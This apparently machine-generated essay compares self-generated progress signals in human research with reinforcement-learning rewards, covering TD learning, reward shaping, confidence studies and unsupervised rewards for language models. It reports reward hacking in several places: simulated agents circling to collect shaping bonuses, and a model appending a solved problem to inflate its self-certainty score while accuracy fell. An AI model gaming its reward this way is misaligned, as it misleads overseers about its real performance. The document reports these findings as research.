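# Self-generated signals of progress in human research and their machine counterparts

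## Rare feedback in research and the case for self-generated signals

A research project commonly runs for months and ends in one verdict. A doctoral student in microbiology might spend nine months finding out whether a compound slows the growth of a bacterium. She chooses the strain, the dose and the controls, decides which odd readings to investigate and which to dismiss as contamination, and drops one line of work to spend more time on another. Then a journal accepts or rejects the paper, or another laboratory tries to replicate the result and succeeds or fails. This verdict is external feedback, a judgement from outside the learner, and it comes only once for several hundred decisions.

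Some feedback is faster. An experiment can give a result within hours or days, and an error in the analysis code may show up in minutes. But an instrument reading doesn't show whether the experiment was worth running, and it can take months or years to learn whether the question behind it was a good one.

In the meantime, the student feels sure of one result and uneasy about another, a stray colony on a plate surprises her, and one of her ideas seems more promising than the rest. These are self-generated signals, evaluations of her own progress that she produces before any external feedback arrives. They clearly guide her daily work, but it is harder to say whether she also learns from them and how much of her eventual skill comes from them. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which actions followed by reward become more likely, have studied the same problem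 of rare feedback in machines for decades, and their vocabulary makes the question more precise.

### Reward, policy and value

A reward is a number the learner receives that measures how well things just went. The policy is the part of the learner that chooses what to do next, given its situation (the "state"). Reward is dense when it arrives at many steps and sparse when it arrives rarely, often only at the end. If the student's project earns 1 for success or 0 for failure at the end, and nothing before that, her reward is about as sparse as possible.

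Sparse reward makes credit assignment difficult, because it is hard to work out which earlier steps helped or hurt the result. The crudest solution is to credit every step of a successful project equally, including the mistakes. Andrej Karpathy's criticism of training language models on outcomes alone starts from this weakness. Equal credit works tolerably well over thousands of projects, because good choices turn up in successes more often than bad ones do and the noise averages out, but it works badly over the few dozen projects of a career. A yes-or-no verdict on a project with a one-in-ten chance of success provides about 0.47 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

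The usual remedy is a value function, which predicts partway through a task how much reward is still to come. In machine learning, a trained value function is also called a critic. For the student, whose only reward is 1 for success, the value of her present situation is the probability that the project will succeed from here. Although value depends on reward, a learner with a good value function can choose sensibly on days when no reward arrives, which is most days in research.

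### The temporal-difference error

A value function also gives the learner something to learn from before the end. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, defines the temporal-difference error as

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Here s is the state before a step and s′ the state after it, V is the value function, and r is any reward that came with the step. The discount factor γ ranges from 0 to 1, and lower values make later rewards count for less. At γ = 1, a success in ten years counts as much as one tomorrow. The formula compares the forecast made before the step with a slightly better informed one made after it. The learner can use the result both to move the old forecast a little towards the new one and to make that step more or less likely in future.

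Suppose γ = 1 and the student initially gives her project a 0.10 chance of success. A pilot experiment goes well, and she raises the estimate to 0.30. Then a check on the controls fails, and she lowers it to 0.15. In the end the project succeeds, which brings a reward of 1. The value of the final state is 0 because no more reward follows.

| Step | r | V(s) | V(s′) | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot goes well | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
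| Check fails | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Project succeeds | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | +0.85 |

The errors sum to 0.90, which is the outcome minus the first estimate. The intermediate estimates don't affect the sum, because each is added once and subtracted once. The general identity in *Temporal-Difference Learning* is exact only if the value function stays fixed during the episode, but it holds approximately if the learner makes only small revisions.

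The textbook illustrates this with a drive home from work. The driver expects the trip to take 30 minutes, raises the forecast to 40 when it is raining at the car, lowers it to 35 after a quick run on the highway, returns to 40 behind a slow truck, and reaches 43 on the home street, which proves correct. A Monte Carlo learner waits for the outcome, so it can correct its forecasts only on arrival, moving each of them towards 43. A temporal-difference learner moves each forecast towards the next one, by +10, −5, +5, +3 and 0 minutes, and can do so during the drive. A driver who has been stuck in traffic for 25 minutes and expects another 25 can already tell that a 30-minute forecast was too low.

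So the errors spread a late verdict over the steps that led to it, and how well they do this depends on the estimates. If the student's project fails instead of succeeding, her errors are +0.20, −0.15 and −0.15, which sum to −0.10. A colleague running the same project might be overly impressed by the pilot, raise her estimate from 0.10 to 0.90, and lower it only to 0.85 after the failed check. Her errors are +0.80, −0.05 and −0.85, which also sum to −0.10 because the first estimate and the verdict determine the total. But she has learned to overvalue a striking pilot and nearly ignore a failed check, and most of the blame has gone to whatever she did last. Many more projects would correct her, because the large final error would lower the value she attaches to a striking pilot, but few researchers can do that many.

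### Ten years without a payoff

In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the textbook's first author, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a more extreme case than research. A startup founder may wait ten years for a payoff, yet founders still set intermediate goals and can tell whether they are getting closer. Patel asked how an AI might do the same. Sutton replied that the field knows the answer very well, and that it is temporal-difference learning. A chess player wants to win the game but needs to learn from shorter-term events. Taking a piece, for example, raises the player's prediction of winning, and that increase immediately reinforces the move that led to it. Likewise, when a founder makes progress, she thinks success is more likely, and her increased confidence rewards the step that caused it.

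This account of the mechanism seems right, but it leaves open how the estimates become accurate. A chess program can learn what a captured bishop is worth because it finishes a great many games. For the same reason, a program that learns noughts and crosses by this method can start with a value of 0.5 for every undecided position. But a founder who sells one company a decade gets perhaps four outcomes in a working life. If she rightly becomes more confident of success when the first large customer signs, she can hardly have learned to do so from those four outcomes.

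Patel also asked whether temporal-difference learning takes in enough information for someone who has to learn a whole job, including its clients and unwritten rules. Sutton answered that people do not learn from reward alone. His agent has four parts: a policy, a value function, a perceptual component that works out what situation the agent is in, and a model that predicts the results of each action. The agent learns this model from everything it senses, and predicting reward is a small but crucial part of the model. Similarly, a microbiologist learns how bacteria behave by watching them, whether or not a journal accepts a paper about it.

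### When an extra reward is harmless

A learner that rewards itself along the way risks working for the wrong thing. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give an example in which a bicycle loses 1 point for each move on a short track and gains 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward now gains 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point on every round trip and scores more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. Something similar happened in a 1998 experiment that Klassen quotes, in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated rider for driving towards the goal and did not penalise driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

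Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are free of this fault. Assign to every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pay for each transition the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The best policy with the bonus is then also the best policy without it. On Klassen's track, a move forward would earn an extra 3 and a move back would lose an extra 3, so a round trip would gain nothing. The proof uses the same cancellation as the sum of temporal-difference errors. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) writes the sum of the discounted bonuses along a path of T steps as γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the task never ends, and if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term goes to zero and the sum depends only on the starting state. For tasks that do end, the potential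 of every final state is set to zero by standard convention.

A bonus for transitions that does not derive from a potential can change the best policy, though not necessarily in every task. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated machine learning, restates the theorem that for each such bonus there is some environment in which every policy that is optimal with the bonus is suboptimal without it.

If Φ is the learner's own value function, the bonus is the temporal-difference error without the outside reward. Sutton's founder, who is rewarded by rises in her own belief, therefore receives a harmless bonus if falls in belief penalize her as much as equal rises reward her, and if the running total returns to zero when the venture ends. A researcher who enjoys every promising start and feels no loss on abandoning it violates both conditions. She would collect the most reward by starting projects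 and finishing none, like the bicycle going round in circles. People also revise their standards as they learn, whereas the classical theorem assumes a fixed potential. For a potential that changes during training, Bahrpeyma gives a corrected form, in which the bonus uses the updated potential for the new state and the earlier version for the state just left.

The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but it doesn't guarantee faster learning. With a poorly chosen potential, the learner may take far longer to find that policy, and a researcher with a few dozen projects ahead of her may never find it. A good potential can substantially reduce learning time, as Ng and colleagues reported. In one of their test tasks, an agent crosses a grid and must collect numbered flags in order. The potential is a rough estimate of the steps remaining, based on the flags already collected,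 much as a research group might count milestones. The ideal potential is the true value of each state under the best policy. With that potential, as *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) recounts, the value function of the modified task is zero everywhere, and the learner only has to find out which actions are worse than the best one.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares a learner that receives a potential-based bonus with one that receives no bonus but starts with the potential added to its value estimates. Given the same experience, both make the same updates, and under almost all the usual rules for choosing actions they behave identically. The proof covers Q-learning, a method that stores a value for each action in each state, and Wiewiora extends it to other temporal-difference methods. For such learners, a harmless dense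 reward is equivalent to prior knowledge. But in tasks where the learner has to reach a goal, initial estimates that are too low can make the time to the first success grow exponentially with the size of the task, while optimistic ones keep the growth polynomial if the environment involves no chance.

### Two readings of human research skill

People become good at research with very few verdicts on their work. One interpretation is that a capable learner needs little reward because it learns mostly by observing the world and building a model of it, as Sutton describes. An occasional acceptance or failed replication is then enough to point that knowledge in a useful direction. On this view, people are evidence that sparse reward can work, and machines that learn poorly from it have a defective learning method.

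The other reading is that people do not learn from sparse reward at all, because they make their own dense reward. The student's external verdict arrives once in nine months, but her confidence, surprise and sense of promise change many times a day, and each change can reinforce or discourage what she has just done. The content of those signals must then come from somewhere other than the verdicts. Evolution may supply some of it, and would supply a good deal if, as Ilya Sutskever suggests, emotions serve people as a value function. Earlier learning may also contribute, since years of school problems and short experiments with quick answers may leave estimates that carry over to longer work. A third possible source is culture. A supervisor who tells the student that her control is useless gives her a value estimate learned from someone else's failed project. In the interview, Patel brought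 up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that nobody could reason out from scratch how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to begin by imitating its elders. Sutton accepted this, but he thought imitation was a small addition to trial-and-error and prediction learning, which people share with other animals.

Wiewiora's equivalence makes the two readings more similar than they look. Both fit a person who starts with good estimates and learns from few verdicts. The readings still differ on where the knowledge of what counts as progress comes from, so they lead to different expectations about training research agents.

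If little reward is enough, developers can let an agent carry out long projects, reward it on the final result, and put their effort into better learning methods and models of the world. Intermediate scores would at most speed up learning, and they would introduce errors of their own. The agent's judgement should improve after a modest number of finished projects, even in fields where nobody has graded its intermediate steps.

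If people supply most of their own reward, an agent trained only on the outcomes of finished projects should need far more of them than any human career contains, and the shortfall should be worst where projects are longest. A good internal evaluator should cut that number sharply. However, the quality of the evaluator would then limit how good the agent could become. Under strong training pressure, the agent would also learn to exploit the evaluator's flaws. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

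Language models complicate the test because they start from a vast amount of human writing, much of it by researchers explaining what they found promising and why. Patel suggested to Sutton that imitating such text gives a model a reasonable starting point for later learning from experience. Sutton disagreed because he thinks imitation involves no goal, so there is nothing to check the supposed knowledge against. If Patel is correct, a language model may already hold a rough copy of the estimates that human researchers pass on to one another. Success at learning research from final outcomes would then favour the little-reward reading only if the model had been a poor judge of promising work before that training.

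## Confidence as a substitute for feedback

If people supply most of their own reward, they should be able to improve at a task when nobody tells them whether they were right. Psychologists have repeatedly shown that this happens in perception, where people get better at seeing faint or noisy patterns through practice alone. The obvious candidate for the missing reward is confidence, a person's sense of how likely her latest judgement is to be correct.

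### Learning to see without being told

*Mesolimbic confidence signals guide perceptual learning in the absence of external feedback* (Guggenmos, Wilbertz and colleagues, 2016) tested this idea on 29 women in a brain scanner. On each trial, a striped patch tilted 20 degrees to one side or the other of a reference axis appeared in visual noise for a tenth of a second. The participant set a slider to show how confident she was, then reported the direction of the tilt. She got no feedback at any point. The experimenters kept adjusting the contrast so that she would be right about 80% of the time, which made the contrast she needed a measure of her skill.

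During training, the average contrast needed fell from 8.64% to 7.68%. In separate tests before and after, participants improved on the axis they had practised (vertical for some, horizontal for others) but not on the other, so they had not simply got used to the equipment. A difference between the two axes was still detectable ten weeks later. Participants' accuracy was close to chance when they rated their confidence lowest, and it rose steadily with confidence.

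To explain the learning, Guggenmos and colleagues put confidence where a standard model has reward. If c is the confidence on this trial and c̄ is a running average of past confidence, the learning signal is

δ = c − c̄.

Confidence acts as a reward when it is higher than expected and as a punishment when it is lower. The expected level then moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the confidence just felt, and the median fitted value of that fraction was 0.53. A participant who expects 0.60 and feels 0.80 gets an error of +0.20 and expects about 0.71 next time. If she then feels 0.60, the error is −0.11, although the same confidence would have produced no error the first time. Steady high confidence therefore soon stops being rewarding, because the expected level catches up with it.

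The error changes how the participant reads the picture. In the model, detectors for the two tilts feed two decision units. Connections from a detector to its matching unit carry signal, and those to the opposite unit carry noise. Each connection changes in proportion to δ and to the activity at both of its ends, so an unexpectedly confident trial strengthens the most active connections and an unexpectedly doubtful one weakens them. When the researchers fitted the model to the data, the signal connections strengthened over the session and the noise connections weakened. Participants with larger changes in these connections tended to improve more.

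Activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region that also responds to unexpected rewards, rose and fell with δ. Participants with a stronger response there learned more, but the correlation was significant only on the left side (r = 0.40, against 0.27 on the right). This is suggestive, but it is a correlation across 29 people. No condition manipulated confidence while holding everything else constant, so something else may have driven the learning. *Distinct basal ganglia contributions to learning from implicit and explicit value signals* mentions mere exposure to the stimulus as one possibility.

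### Confidence without new evidence

The striped patches gave participants fresh evidence on every trial, but *The value of confidence* (Ptasczynski, Steinecker and colleagues, 2022) withheld it for part of each block. The 64 participants repeatedly chose between pairs of unfamiliar symbols, each worth a different average amount of money, and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. In the first part of a block, a scratch card showed what the chosen symbol had earned. The card then stayed covered for 5 to 15 trials, although participants knew that the hidden money still counted, before the earnings were shown again.

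While the cards were covered, participants learned nothing new about them and their accuracy did not change, but they became more confident in their preferences. Their choices also seemed to become more consistent. The share of participants who repeated all their earlier choices rose from 19% the second time they saw a pair to 64% the third time, though the overall trend fell just short of significance (p = 0.064).

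The best-fitting of six models again used confidence as a reward. When a participant chooses a symbol, its value v changes by

v ← v + κ(c − c̄),

where κ sets how strongly confidence affects value. The average c̄ covers all the symbols together. A favourite that always inspires more confidence than the rest can therefore keep gaining value for a long time. With a separate average for each symbol, the error would shrink as confidence in the favourite became familiar.

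This might help by keeping a correct preference from fading in memory, but the preference may be wrong. Payouts varied with a standard deviation of 10 euros, while the average payouts of the symbols in a block differed by only 3 or 6 euros. If a participant sees one payout from each of two symbols whose averages are 6 euros apart, she will rank them wrongly about a third of the time. The rule would then make her more confident in the wrong ranking.

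The evidence for the rule is weaker than the evidence for the rise in confidence. The model predicts a small gain in accuracy that did not appear, and participants' direct ratings of the symbols did not spread apart significantly. A model of simple habit correctly predicts the flat accuracy but not the growing confidence. Ptasczynski and colleagues acknowledge that the effects may be a false positive. Participants whose values moved more in response to money also showed larger movements in response to confidence (r = 0.52), which supports a shared mechanism.

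### The song a finch remembers

*Correctness is its own reward* describes how a young male zebra finch learns to sing in two stages. He first memorises the courtship song of an adult tutor, and later practises alone until his own song resembles it. No other bird has to reward his good attempts. According to *Integrative neural mechanisms for social communication of learned vocal behavior*, neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a source of the brain chemical dopamine, fire in patterns that depend on the errors the bird hears in his own song. These signals seem to matter for learning, since young finches copied their tutors less well when experimenters depleted dopamine in Area X, a region of the song system to which these neurons project. *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds*, the review that reports this result, adds that adult finches need neurons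 on the same pathway to adjust their song in response to outside reinforcement.

The finch judges each attempt himself, but against a template he learned from his tutor. Practising alone can therefore bring him closer to a good copy of the tutor's song, though any error in the template would presumably end up in his song. Similarly, a doctoral student can make real progress alone for months by comparing her draft with papers she admires, because she has already learned the standard.

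### Certainty as a training reward

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities give a direct measure of certainty. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, trained models with that measure as the only reward. For an answer of T tokens and a vocabulary of N tokens, the reward is

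self-certainty = (1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ) = −(1/(T·N)) Σₜ Σⱼ ln(N·pₜ(j)).

Here pₜ(j) is the probability of token j at step t, and U is the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities score 0. Probabilities of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 score 0.43, while 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score 2.08.

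The model writes seven answers to each problem, and training makes the answers with above-average certainty more likely and the others less likely. This closely resembles the rule that Guggenmos and colleagues proposed for people, except that the baseline comes from other answers to the same problem instead of earlier trials.

Zhao and colleagues compared this reward with two others, one for matching the correct answer and one for matching the model's own most common answer. They trained a version of the model with each reward on 7,500 mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage correct for Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with about 3 billion parameters, on two mathematics tests (GSM8K and MATH500) and two programming tests.

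| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Training on certainty alone recovered most of the gain in mathematics and worked better than training on correct answers for code, which the training problems did not cover. But the models probably didn't learn much new mathematics. A smaller version with 1.5 billion parameters went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, and it had started so low because it answered chat-style questions with repetitive nonsense. Training seems mainly to have taught it to use abilities it already had.

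Certainty is also open to reward hacking. When a frozen copy of the original model did the scoring, the model in training learned after about 100 updates to append a second, already solved problem to its answer, which raised the certainty score while accuracy collapsed. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by always scoring with the current model.

### Agreement as a training reward

The "most common answer" reward comes from Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning. The model answers each test question 64 times and takes the most frequent answer, y, as the label. The reward for answer yᵢ is

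R(yᵢ) = 1 if yᵢ = y, and 0 otherwise.

The model trains on the test questions without seeing their answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a hard school mathematics competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Prior knowledge mattered within mathematics too. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 45 points on the easiest fifth of the difficulty scale and 17 on the hardest.

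A formula from He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, shows what the reward does to a single question. If the most common answer has probability p, and training runs to its optimum with that label fixed, the new probability is

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β controls how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. Suppose e^(1/β) = 2, so that each round doubles the odds of the most common answer.

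On question A, the model gives the right answer 40% of the time, one wrong answer 30%, and other wrong answers the remaining 30%. On question B, it gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 30%, and other wrong answers the remaining 30%. Assume that the model's most frequent answer always wins the 64-sample vote.

| Round | Right answer, question A | Popular wrong answer, question B | Right answer, question B |
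|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 57% | 57% | 21% |
| 2 | 73% | 73% | 14% |
| 3 | 84% | 84% | 8% |
| 5 | 96% | 96% | 2% |

The calculation for the winning answer is the same in both cases because the reward doesn't depend on the truth. On A, training turns a weak preference for the right answer into near certainty. On B, it nearly eliminates an answer the model used to give three times in ten. Each round of real training moves the model only part of the way, but in the same direction.

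Such errors should be common on hard problems, where a majority may reflect a systematic bias, as *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Yet on AIME 2024 the model improved a great deal, even though the initial majority label was right only 37% of the time. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the "lucky hit", in which a wrong answer differs from a wrong label and so correctly gets a reward of 0. The model's early answers were so scattered that the most common one made up only 16.6% of them, and 92% of the rewards were correct.

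That figure makes the method look better than it is. If the majority is wrong, only wrong answers earn a reward, however many other wrong answers correctly earn nothing. These accidentally correct zeros also become rarer as the answers converge. On question B, 30% of the rewards are correct at the start, all of them zeros given to the less popular wrong answers. After five rounds, only about 2% are correct.

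A better explanation for much of the gain is that training on one question affects the others. He et al. trained a model separately on six problems for which the rewarded answer was mostly wrong. On two problems outside the training set, it went from wrong answers to right ones. This effect would also help explain how a model can outperform its original majority vote, as Zuo et al. found.

### Collapse under longer training

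*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that agreement rewards initially produced results comparable to training on correct answers. The models then began to optimise consistency at the expense of correctness, with a risk of eventual collapse. The paper proposes stopping early or ordering the problems by difficulty. *No Free Lunch* (2025) examines three rewards based on certainty, including self-certainty, but not majority voting.

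He and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority votes and once with correct answers. At first, training with majority votes worked as well or better. Later, the model agreed with itself more and more while its accuracy on separate tests fell. The researchers tuned four training settings for each of five internal rewards, and nearly every version eventually got worse. Even the most stable settings for majority voting failed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the data.

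The form of the failure depended on the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer favoured short answers, because each extra token multiplies that probability by a number below 1. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting and self-certainty. Scoring with the current model, the safeguard that Zhao and colleagues found, therefore prevents one kind of cheating but probably only delays the general decline.

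When the researchers trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding it for certainty, its preferred answer changed between right and wrong in only three cases. In the other 22, it became more certain of the answer it already preferred.

Over the same 600 updates, models trained on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set changes the model's answers to those few problems and leaves its general behaviour mostly intact. When they trained on 32 problems for which almost every initial majority answer was wrong, scores on two other mathematics tests still rose. The model can hardly have learned how to solve those problems from a reward that was nearly always wrong. Training may instead have strengthened a general habit, such as committing to an answer the model already favoured, which helps when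 that answer is right.

Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse under majority voting also gained more when they later trained on correct answers. This suggests that confidence rewards draw on knowledge a model already has, and that they work for longer when the model has more of it. Wiewiora similarly found that potential-based bonuses were equivalent to prior knowledge.

Several groups have tried to make the votes more trustworthy. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding an answer only when agreement is strong, and using negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. This should help with weak majorities, but a model's answers can also agree strongly on a mistake. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same loop as question B, in which a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round. It uses external tools to check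 the answers before the vote. The check can overturn a false majority because it brings in information from outside the model, which a model's written assessment of its own answer may not do.

### False beliefs in people

Ptasczynski's participants resemble a model in the early part of such a run. They grew more confident and apparently more consistent, but no more accurate. Their accuracy did not fall either, but they had at most 15 trials without feedback, and the models needed far longer to collapse. Participants' choices improved when feedback returned, so it could still correct them. They remained slightly more confident than in blocks with uninterrupted feedback (0.58 against 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the effect of the trials without feedback was small.

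Cognitive dissonance may also harden false beliefs. In Leon Festinger's theory, a person who has made a difficult choice comes to value the chosen option more, to ease her doubts about the one she gave up. The choices she made with the least confidence should therefore change her preferences most. The confidence model instead predicts that she reinforces the choices she felt surest about. Ptasczynski and colleagues note that almost nobody has measured confidence in experiments on dissonance, so the two accounts remain largely untested against each other.

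The two experiments with people apply to different parts of a researcher's work. A microbiologist who examines hundreds of plates is in the position of Guggenmos's participants. Each plate gives her new evidence, her confidence probably tracks her accuracy, and she may well learn to read colonies better without anyone marking her answers. Her belief that the compound is worth studying is more like a preference for a covered scratch card. She can return to that belief every day for nine months and feel surer each time, although the plates provide little evidence for or against it. Asking herself again is of limited use for the same reason that 64 answers from one model are a poor substitute for 64 independent opinions.

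## Curiosity and the choice of what to explore

Asking herself again adds little, so the microbiologist needs new evidence, and she could collect far more than she has time for. She could test another dose, sequence the stray colony, or find out how the compound enters the cell. Curiosity, the desire to find something out, influences which of these she does. Unlike surprise, curiosity comes before a result, so it can guide her well only if it predicts where she will learn something.

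### A gap in knowledge

In *The psychology of curiosity*, Loewenstein (1994) described curiosity as a form of deprivation that arises when a person notices a gap in their knowledge or understanding. He wanted to explain why curiosity is intense but passes quickly, why people act on it impulsively, and why the answer tends to disappoint them.

The gap can be wider for someone who knows a little than for someone who knows nothing. A student who has never heard of efflux pumps has no questions about them. Once she reads that some bacteria pump antibiotics back out of the cell, she may badly want to know whether hers do. In *The Wick in the Candle of Learning*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues set out to test a version of the theory in which a little knowledge sharply raises the level a person aspires to, so the gap first grows as she learns and later closes.

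Nineteen students read 40 trivia questions, guessed each answer, and rated both their curiosity and their confidence P that the guess was right. The fitted curve was

curiosity = −0.49 − 0.39P + 4.77P(1 − P),

in standard deviations from each student's own average. It starts at −0.49 for a pure guess, peaks at about +0.52 when P is 0.46, and falls to −0.88 when the student is certain. In a further experiment, students gave up scarce tokens or waiting time to see answers, and did so more often when they were more curious.

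People also seem to be more curious when they feel close to an answer. In McNeely-White and Cleary's *Piquing Curiosity* (2023), when participants failed to recall something, they were more curious if they had a sense of déjà vu, and they used more of a limited budget to find out the answer. They also came up with more wrong information. So a person may feel close to an answer, and search harder for it, without being any closer.

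### Learning progress

Uncertainty alone is not a good guide to what is worth exploring. The term P(1 − P) is largest for a fair coin toss, but watching a thousand tosses doesn't help anyone predict the next one. This problem doesn't show up with trivia questions, because learning the answer removes the uncertainty.

According to the learning-progress account, interest follows the rate at which predictions improve. If ē is the average error on topic i over a batch of predictions, then

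LPᵢ = ēᵢ(earlier batch) − ēᵢ(latest batch).

Suppose the student makes yes-or-no predictions about three topics. The first is how her strain grows in standard broth, which she has mastered. The second is how it responds to the compound, which she is still learning. The third is whether the last digit of an instrument reading will be odd or even, which is random.

| Topic | Error, earlier batch | Error, latest batch | Learning progress |
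|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in broth | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Response to the compound | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Last digit of the reading | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

A learner who studied whatever she predicted worst would choose the last digit, while one who followed learning progress would choose the compound. If the second learner's error on the compound fell to 0.15, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.05 in later batches, her progress would be 0.15, 0.09, 0.01 and 0, and she would move on. She would often appear to prefer topics of medium difficulty, because those are usually the ones where practice helps.

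### People choosing what to learn

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people track their progress like this. The analysis covered 382 people who played an online game with four families of cartoon monsters. On each trial, participants saw a member of one family, guessed which of two foods it liked, and found out at once whether they were right. In the easiest family, the members differed in one feature, which determined the food. The next family also had a second, irrelevant feature. In the hardest learnable family, the food depended on two features together. In the last family, the computer assigned the food at random every time, so practice couldn't help. After 15 compulsory trials on each family, participants chose which family to play on each of 250 further trials.

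The researchers told 196 participants to learn as much as they could about all the families because a test would follow. The other 186 had no such goal. The goal led people to attempt harder families, including the random one, which was impossible to learn. The group with the goal spent 37% of its free trials on the random family, more than on any other, while the group without it spent 23% there and favoured the easiest family. Even so, 88 people in the first group mastered all three learnable families, compared with 52 in the second.

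To find out what drove these choices, Ten and colleagues gave each family a utility

U = w₁·PC + w₂·LP,

where PC is the share of correct guesses over the last 15 trials and LP is the change in that share between the earlier and later part of the same trials. The weights w₁ and w₂ differ from person to person. For more than 70% of participants in each group, this model explained the choices better than a model with only one of the two terms, even after a penalty for the extra weight. People therefore seem to respond to their progress as well as to their success rate.

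But progress probably attracted some participants and put others off. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average weight on progress was only 0.06 in the group with a test and 0.08 in the other, with a standard deviation of about 0.64 in both.

Of the people whose choices depended mainly on progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought a low success rate. The second group increasingly chose the random family over the hardest learnable one. This fits the theory, but the researchers grouped people by the choices they had made. Someone who is good at the hard family will improve there and may stay because she is succeeding, which would look like a preference for progress. An experiment that gave people false information about their progress could separate the two explanations.

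Ten and colleagues expect progress to matter more in real science, where unlearnable questions are common, than in a game with only one such question. The microbiologist also has a harder task than the participants in their study, who learned after every guess whether they were right.

### Cost and usefulness

A good choice of what to study depends on how much time and effort the answer will take. In *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity*, Liquin (2026) tested whether curiosity does too, in three preregistered experiments with 419 people. In the first, participants knew they would have to press a key either 15 or 60 times to see the answer to a trivia question. They rated their curiosity, on a scale from 1 to 7, at 3.53 when the answer took 15 presses and 3.56 when it took 60.

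In the third experiment, participants saw the answer only if they solved a word puzzle within nine seconds. They solved 95% of the easy puzzles they tried and 42% of the hard ones. Among those who had to attempt every puzzle, average curiosity was 4.18 before easy puzzles and 4.17 before hard ones. Participants who could skip puzzles attempted 9.1 out of 10 easy ones and 8.0 out of 10 hard ones. So effort affected which puzzles people attempted but not how curious they said they were. Liquin tentatively suggests that curiosity reflects what a person would learn from the answer, without accounting for whether she will get it.

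The effort required was small, since 60 key presses took less than 12 seconds, and it was unrelated to the subject of the question. In organic chemistry, by contrast, hard work often means that learning will be slow, and Liquin thinks curiosity might well fall in such a case. Still, if the result extends to research, a student may feel equally drawn to a question that takes an afternoon and one that takes half a year, and would have to consider the difference in time separately.

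People also want information that has no use. Kim, Sakaki and Murayama (2023), in *Metacognition of curiosity*, had 243 people play a game in which a face-down card won them points if it showed a heart. The card turned over after five seconds, but players could reveal it early, usually for a fee. Revealing it early didn't change the card or the length of the trial. Before each block of eight cards, players predicted how often they would do this. In two of the five versions, players never saw the cards they didn't reveal, though they still learned their total score at the end of the block.

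Players revealed cards about 6.6 percentage points more often than they had predicted. The error persisted over as many as 18 blocks, even though players could have learned from the earlier ones. In a separate experiment with 336 people, those who made no prediction revealed cards even more often than those who did. Kim and colleagues tested only one rather artificial game, so the size of the error may not carry over to other settings. But a researcher who allows an hour for an interesting side question should probably expect to spend longer on it.

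### The noise trap

The learning-progress account originated in artificial intelligence and robotics, as Liquin notes. In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for improvements in its predictions. Such a reward is intrinsic, meaning that it is computed from the agent's own state and not from success at a task. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, who co-authored the monster experiment, later developed robots that tracked their prediction errors in different kinds of activity and practised those in which the errors were falling fastest.

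A simpler method became popular in the late 2010s because it suited large neural networks. The agent predicts what it will observe next and receives its prediction error as a reward. Unfamiliar places are hard to predict, so the agent goes to them. As it learns what they contain, the reward shrinks and the agent goes elsewhere.

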